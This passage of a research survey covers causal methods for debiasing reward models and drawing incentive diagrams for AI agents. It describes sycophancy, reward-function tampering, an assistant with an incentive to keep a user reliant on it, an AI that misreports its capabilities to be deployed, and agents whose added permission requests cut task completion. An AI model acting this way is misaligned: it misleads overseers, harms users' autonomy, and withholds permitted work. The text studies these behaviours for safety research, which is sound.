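In Wang and colleagues' causal graph, a reward that ignores length must be statistically independent of length, but they acknowledge that a reward can be independent of length without ignoring it. In the invented example, long answers really are better on average, so a reward independent of length has to cancel that advantage. If all the quantities are normally distributed, reading − ½ × length is exactly independent of length. But padding an answer by one unit now lowers its reward by half a point, so length still affects the reward, in the opposite direction. A second version of the method compares preferred answers only with other preferred answers, and rejected with rejected, which allows for a real link between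 length and quality.

To test the method on flattery, Wang and colleagues put "Yes, you are right" at the start of the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and of the rejected answer in the other 20%. They then trained Llama 3 8B with each reward model and drew 50 answers to each test prompt. With the ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 answers for 92.7% of prompts. The basic penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the second version to 19.8%. However, the user's suggested answer in these prompts was correct, so the test measured whether the model had learned to use the phrase, not whether it would agree with false claims.

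Results on other biases were mixed. One test used restaurant reviews in which every positive example mentioned a particular topic. The second version cut the bias linked to prices from 18.9 to 0.5 and raised accuracy on reviews that mentioned prices from 71% to 99%. It also reduced bias in film reviews, but accuracy fell by as much as 21 percentage points. The basic penalty removed less of the bias in film reviews but raised accuracy. On a test of discrimination by gender, race and age, the average score fell from 0.121 to 0.058 with the basic penalty and to 0.084 with the second version.

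### Changing one cause of quality at a time

A penalty only works on features that someone has thought to list. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start from the causes of quality instead. Their method, Crome, creates extra training pairs:

1. A language model lists the attributes that make an answer to the question good, such as accuracy and relevance.
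2. It rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The better version gets the label "preferred".
3. The researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie, since neither answer is any use there.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original data.

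The rewrites only approximate interventions on one cause at a time, because a more complete answer is usually longer as well. The ties are meant to correct for this by teaching the reward model to give no credit for length and style when the content is irrelevant. Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised setting, the number of irrelevant features has little effect on how much data the method needs. But the proof assumes that changing a cause of quality never changes an irrelevant feature, and this assumption fails when making an answer more complete also makes it longer.

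They trained on UltraFeedback and compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that adds answers written for other prompts. RewardBench measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. With Gemma 2 9B and the Bradley–Terry model, the results were:

| Method | Average | Safety | Reasoning | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1% | 69.3% | 91.2% | 58.9% |
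| RRM | 83.5% | 73.1% | 94.4% | 69.2% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 84.1% | 95.7% | 65.8% |

Most of Crome's gain over RRM came from safety, and it did worse on difficult chat. With a reward model that compares the two answers directly, Crome led RRM by more, averaging 87.8% against 82.5%. That version also beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording that leave the meaning unchanged, but rewording still cut its accuracy by 19.8%, only slightly less than RRM's 21.5%. When each reward model chose the best of 32 answers, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's choice in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary model's in 21.9%.

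### Biases that move

Correcting one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with a reward that penalised longer answers. As they increased the penalty, average answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused these changes. This is probably because expressing doubt takes words, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers.

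A benchmark like RewardBench can't reliably reveal such a shift. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias or went too far, even if the score uses the true reward. The trained model produces different answers from those in the test set, and the correction may behave differently on them. To find out whether the correction worked, developers have to train models with and without it and compare several features of their answers.

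None of the 30 published methods that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed had enough evidence to rule out these failures. Both causal remedies were among the 12 that came closest, because language models trained or selected with them had improved. In the 2026 version of Crome, the model trained with Crome's reward had a length-adjusted win rate of 59.9%, compared with 52.4% for the model trained with the ordinary reward. That study tracked length and refusals, but not confidence or flattery.

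Current reward models still have these biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models and found that several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, penalise long answers. On questions the models could otherwise answer, they preferred a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a single direction from their activations reduced the biases involving length and expressions of doubt. The same method didn't work for flattery, because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

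### Who decides what causes quality?

Both remedies depend on a judgement about which features matter. Wang and colleagues choose the irrelevant features by hand, and note that "true" causality in their paper means what the user believes to be true. Crome leaves the choice to a language model. If that model listed a confident tone as part of a good answer, Crome would train the reward model to favour confidence. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker model choosing the attributes, and Crome still beat RRM on RewardBench, by 85.2% to 82.5%. This shows that the method doesn't need the strongest available model, but both language models could have made the same mistake about which attributes matter.

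In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reward answers from which a decoder can reconstruct the prompt, so they don't need a list of attributes. This raised a 9B model's RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%. But accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, even though the researchers switched the criterion off in extreme cases. A good reply to a harmful request doesn't give the user what they asked for, so fit to the prompt isn't always a cause of quality.

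*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) points out that hidden causes are generally impossible to identify from observations without further assumptions, even when the causes are independent of one another. Lamparth and colleagues observe that the paper's own guarantee holds only if an assumed causal graph is correct. Many features also matter in some answers but not in others. For example, extra length is padding in a reply to a yes-or-no question but may be essential in a set of instructions.

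Annotators' choices may not reveal what they value. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes have no preference between two answers, so their choice reflects the wording or order of the question. It recommends asking again under varied conditions and checking whether the choices agree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines why annotators might split evenly between two answers. They may belong to two groups with opposite values, or they may all be indifferent and forced to choose. A compromise might please neither group, but it would be harmless if everyone is indifferent.

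### What a better reward leaves open

Even a reward that tracked people's values perfectly would not determine what the trained system pursues, just as the correct rewards in the coin game and the code-checking example did not. The formula for the optimal policy shows that when two answers earn the same reward, training leaves their relative probability as it was in the starting model. Lamparth and colleagues' proof uses this dependence. With the same reward model and the same correction, four different starting models lead to four different outcomes, from success to overcorrection.

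Crome's edited answers can help developers find out what a reward model responds to. To find out what the language model trained on that reward pursues, developers would also need to separate the reward model's approval from the quality it is supposed to measure. Højmark and colleagues did something similar by changing o3's beliefs about its grader.

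## Where does the causal graph come from, and how can it be checked?

Most of the methods described so far assume that someone has already drawn the diagram. The example with a mouse and three squares is easy to diagram, but agents built on language models are much harder. Suppose an assistant helps a shop owner with her accounts. In each session it reads her request, looks things up with software tools, replies, and writes notes to a memory file that it will read next time. She rates every session, and the developers train the model on ratings like hers.

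### Two diagrams of the same assistant

A modeller could draw a diagram of a single session, with the reply as the decision and the rating as the utility. Arrows run from the request, the tool results and the old notes to the reply, because the assistant sees them. Arrows also run from the reply to the rating and to the owner's reliance, meaning how much she needs the assistant to do her accounts. Her reliance affects nothing else in this diagram, so the assistant has no instrumental control incentive on it.

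Another modeller could draw two sessions and count both ratings. The owner's reliance now affects the second rating, because she is more grateful for help if she can't do the work herself. This creates the path first reply → reliance → second rating, so a control incentive becomes possible. Suppose she gives these ratings:

| First reply | First rating | Second rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to do the task | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
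| Does the task without explaining | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

The assistant does best by explaining in the one-session diagram, but by leaving her unable to manage alone in the two-session diagram. If it did the task but her reliance stayed where an explanation would have left it, the assistant would earn 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 instead of 1.6, so it has a control incentive on her reliance.

Both diagrams describe the owner correctly, but they differ in which ratings count towards the first reply. Developers can often settle that by reading their training code. If training credits each reply only with its own session's rating, the one-session diagram is right. But developers may also select policies outside training. If they release whichever version customers rate highest over a year, they will favour versions that make customers reliant.

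Merging variables can hide an incentive too. In their comparison of safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues draw reinforcement learning once with a single node for the state of the world and once with a separate node for the reward function. Both diagrams can describe the same system, since the computer that holds the reward function is part of the world. The single-node diagram shows only that the agent has a reason to influence the state, which is what its designers want, while the other also shows a reason to rewrite the reward function.

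### Which variables, and where does the agent end?

A modeller can safely leave out a variable that only passes an influence along. For example, a diagram can omit the ranking software inside a search tool and draw an arrow directly from the query to the results. Leaving out a common cause is riskier, because it can leave a correlation unexplained. If the tax season makes the owner's requests harder and her ratings lower, and the diagram omits the season, then requests and ratings will be correlated in a way that its arrows don't account for.

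The modeller also has to decide where the agent ends. MacDermott and colleagues list separation from the environment as one dimension of agency, and give skin and encrypted internal emails as examples. For the assistant, a natural boundary is the text that enters and leaves the language model, because the rest of the world can affect the model's next word only through that text. This boundary puts the memory file outside the agent and makes writing notes an action, but someone might reasonably count the file as part of the agent.

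Whether a model's memory file counts as part of the agent affects what an examiner finds. Suppose the model writes in the file during one session that the owner dislikes questions, and asks her none in the next. If the file is outside the agent, the model has influenced its own later behaviour by changing what it will read, whereas if the file is inside, the agent has only remembered something.

A tool may be a language model with its own training objective, which raises the question of whether to model it as another agent. Everitt and colleagues faced a similar choice with frameworks in which earlier systems help to train later ones. They treated the helpers as part of the training process, because more agents would have complicated the diagram without giving much insight. Doing the same for the shop assistant's tools could be a mistake, because a tool that finds suppliers isn't a neutral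 source of information if its makers trained it to favour suppliers who pay them. Most diagrams also leave out the developers, as Friedl and colleagues observe, although developers too make decisions with limited information.

A diagram also has to fix the time scale on which the policy adapts. MacDermott and colleagues compare a person who notices the cold and puts on a coat with a species that grows warmer fur over evolutionary time. The assistant can adapt on at least three scales:

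| When the policy adapts | A change that an experimenter could make | What the change requires |
|---|---|---|
| Within a conversation | Tell the assistant that the owner now rates replies for brevity | A new prompt |
| Between sessions | Replace its notes with a record of different ratings | Several replayed sessions |
| Between versions | Change what earns a high rating and train again | A training run |

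The assistant might respond to one of these changes but not to the others. If its behaviour changes only when it is retrained, the arrow from the rating rule to the policy belongs in a diagram of the training process.

One utility node is rarely enough, because developers usually train a model on several things at once. Friedl and colleagues mention that the full training utility might be the lower of two scores, one for answering questions and one for the original task. Suppose one reply scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for honesty, and another scores 0.6 and 0.5. The less honest reply wins by 1.2 to 1.1 if training adds the scores, but loses by 0.5 to 0.2 if training takes the lower one. The arrows are the same either way, so a reader can't tell from the graph which reply training would favour.

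Finally, the graph has to fix the order of the variables, but an agent with tools chooses the order as it works. It may search before writing a note in one session and after writing it in another. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, acknowledge that tree diagrams suit such cases better than graphs without cycles. A modeller can instead number the steps, with one node for the first action, another for its result, and so on. But the assistant sees the whole session so far at every step, so almost every node has an arrow to almost every later one. Twenty actions and their results make 40 nodes and up to 780 arrows. Paths then run from the first action through nearly every other node to the rating, so the graphical tests, which can only rule incentives out, rule out almost none.

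### What data can settle

Observations alone often can't distinguish between causal graphs. If the assistant's logs show that sessions with long notes get high ratings, the notes may help, or easy requests may both leave time for long notes and lead to better replies. Similarly, the graphs a → b → c, a ← b ← c and a ← b → c all imply only that a and c are independent given b. Timestamps rule out some graphs, since a rating can't cause the reply that came before it, but they don't reveal hidden common causes.

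Interventions can reveal more, and software agents are unusually easy to experiment on because a researcher can save a session, change one item and run it again. If deleting the agent's notes changes its next reply, the diagram should have an arrow from notes to reply. *CauProphet* (2026) mentions a similar method called CauAudit, which changes what visual tools return to test whether those results affect an agent's final answer. The altered item has to look natural, because otherwise the agent may be reacting to the tampering.

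Checking a whole diagram takes far more experiments. The agent-discovery procedure tests each arrow while holding every other variable fixed. With ten variables that have two values each, finding everything that affects one of them can take 2⁹ = 512 settings of the other nine. Repeating this for all ten can take 5,120 settings. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient methods exist, but that these usually gain speed by making more assumptions.

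Replaying a session 5,120 times may be feasible. Testing arrows between mechanisms takes more compute, because these arrows show how the policy would change if, for example, owners rated replies differently. If the policy adapts only through training, each combination of settings needs its own training run, so nine mechanisms with two settings each could require 512 runs. Developers could experiment on small models instead, but they would then have to assume that the large model adapts in the same way.

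### Diagrams for large models

Few researchers have built influence diagrams for large language models. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had the agents draw their own. Before a task, the agent lists the chance, decision and utility nodes and the arrows between them. Its prompt then includes a description of the diagram and an instruction to use the diagram to act more safely and helpfully. The agent can revise the diagram as it works.

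On a benchmark of harmful code, GPT-4o refused 46.9% of requests with this method, 30.8% with an existing safety prompt and 17.8% with a basic prompt. The improvement over existing prompts was smaller on a benchmark of openly harmful tasks. On harmless phone tasks, the method reduced task completion by up to 14% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mainly because they asked for permission before reading text messages.

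Drawing a diagram therefore seems to make agents more cautious, but this doesn't mean the diagrams are accurate. A program checks them for cycles, disconnected parts and other structural faults, but it could miss an arrow that points the wrong way. In Hahm and colleagues' example, the utility nodes are helpfulness and safety, which a designer would want the agent to pursue, though an agent that pursued something else could write down the same two nodes.

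*From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) uses a language model to build a causal graph of the errors in an agent's run. The graph can help engineers diagnose a failure, but it describes what went wrong in that run, not what the agent had reason to do. To test an incentive diagram, researchers would have to change its variables one at a time and check whether the agent's behaviour changed as predicted. So far, they have mostly tested single arrows this way, such as the one from a tool's output to an answer.

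### When the system divides the world differently

An examiner's variables may have no counterpart in the system, a problem researchers call ontology mismatch. The shop assistant's examiner uses the owner's reliance as a variable. The network might instead track whether a message will end the conversation quickly, which depends on the owner's confidence, her mood and how busy she is.

Kenton and colleagues point out that a causal model presupposes a definite procedure for measuring and setting each variable. The examiner could lower the owner's reliance by sending her on a bookkeeping course or by finding her an accountant. Both might lower it by the same amount, but the course might also lead her to ask longer questions, and the accountant might lead her to end conversations sooner. If the assistant responds differently in the two cases, it is responding to something besides reliance. An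 examiner can run this check without access to the network, but the check doesn't identify the missing variable.

Asking the assistant may not help either. In Friedl and colleagues' formal model, every variable has a unique name, and questions refer to variables by name. People can't ask this way about a feature they have no word for. They could search the network's activations for the feature, but with a flexible enough mapping they could find almost any variable there.

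Causal representation learning is an attempt to learn both the variables and the graph from raw data, such as images. A typical method trains one network to compress each observation into a few numbers and another to reconstruct the observation from them. Ideally, each number corresponds to a part of the world that can change separately, such as the position of the coin in the video game. Examiners would then not have to guess which variables to use.

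But compression alone can't identify the right variables. Suppose the data come from two hidden causes, a and b, which are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and normally distributed with variance 1, so the data fit either pair equally well. Researchers need further assumptions to choose between the pairs. They often collect data from several environments and assume that only a few mechanisms differ between environments. If the average of b changes and a stays the same, both mixtures change but only one of the true causes does, so this assumption favours a and b.

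This approach can't separate the coin from the far end of the level if the coin is there in every environment. Even when it works, it returns variables without names, so a person has to work out what each one means. Variables learned from the environment may also differ from those that the AI system uses.

### Several agents

Christiano's example of an agent that acts on another's predictions needs a diagram with two decision-makers. In Hammond and colleagues' causal games, each decision and utility node belongs to a particular agent, and the mechanised version adds arrows between the agents' policies. Agent A makes the predictions and agent B acts on them, so they are related like the critic and the actor described earlier. The path world's mechanism → A's policy → B's policy represents the influence that a diagram of B alone would leave out.

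Hammond and colleagues use a model of the UK home insurance market to show how much such responses can matter. Two firms compete for customers, 72% of whom are willing to switch. A policy costs a firm £206 to supply, and switching costs a customer £38. Each firm offers new customers £206 and charges existing ones £244, the most it can charge before they leave. The regulator proposed banning firms from charging new and existing customers different prices, and expected customers to gain. In the model, one firm responds to the ban by charging everyone £288 and the other by charging everyone £250, and the average customer's benefit falls from £52 to about £23. If switching also becomes free, both firms charge £224 and the benefit rises to £72.

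Hammond and colleagues emphasise that the model is highly simplified. They also had to assume how the firms and customers choose, given one another's choices. Even with those assumptions, the model has several possible outcomes, and the share of customers who switch before the ban could be 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72%. Some familiar results about single agents don't hold in games. For example, extra information never makes a lone optimal agent worse off, but it can hurt an agent whose rivals know that it has the information.

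Causal games can therefore represent the incentive in Christiano's example, but they don't always let us predict how the agents will respond to it. Hammond and colleagues leave methods for discovering causal games from data to future work, so the modeller still has to supply the graph. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) shows how to build a game from a structural causal model by treating each agent's moves as interventions, but this also requires someone to supply the causal model first.

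Agents may also disagree about which game they are playing. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends influence diagrams to such cases by giving each agent its own model of the game and of what the others believe. In the paper's example, a person is testing whether an AI reports its capabilities honestly, but the AI thinks the test is for dangerous capabilities. The AI has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. The person can see which it has, but the AI doesn't know that the person can see this. The AI gets 1 if the person deploys it and −1 if not. The person gets 1 for deploying an honest AI, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying the AI.

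Foxabbott and colleagues start with what the AI thinks the person believes, and work outwards:

1. The AI thinks the person expects an honest report and will deploy it only if it reports low capabilities.
2. The AI therefore always reports low capabilities.
3. The person anticipates this, sees the AI's real capabilities, and deploys it only if the report is true.

The AI expects to score 1 every time, but it averages only 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, because the person rejects it whenever it has high capabilities. It would have scored 1 by being honest. A modeller who used either the real game or the AI's mistaken version for both players would not have predicted this result.

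The usual standard in game theory, a Nash equilibrium, is too weak here. It only requires each player's policy to be a best response to the others' policies. The person knows that the AI's version of the game isn't real, so anything they do in it counts as a best response, even acting at random. But the AI has no reason to expect the person to act at random.

This approach extends the analysis of Christiano's example to cases where B misunderstands how A makes its predictions. But the modeller must specify what each agent believes about the others, and those beliefs are usually unknown for trained networks.

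Realistic models also become too large to solve. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) addresses this by joining smaller models at shared variables, called a bridge. It also lets an agent choose how much to remember, with a penalty for remembering more. The shop assistant's notes could form a bridge between two sessions. Suppose each session allows 1,000 policies and the notes can take 10 values. Solving the second session first means checking 1,000 policies for each value of the notes, then 1,000 policies for the first session. This makes 11,000 cases, compared with a million if every pair of policies were checked.

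Benthall and Lujan prove that this shortcut works if the bridge carries no further information about later utility, given the later decisions and what the agent observes when it makes them. In one of their examples, a consumer's past spending creates habits that affect how much they enjoy spending later, so the modeller has to include those habits in the bridge along with savings. For the shop assistant, the modeller would similarly have to include the owner's reliance. But the proof doesn't cover this case, because the assistant can't directly observe the owner's reliance, whereas the consumer observes their own habits.

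Benthall and Lujan's models contain only one decision-maker, so they can't yet represent an agent that acts on another agent's predictions. Benthall and Lujan plan to extend the models to several agents and to develop ways of fitting them to data.
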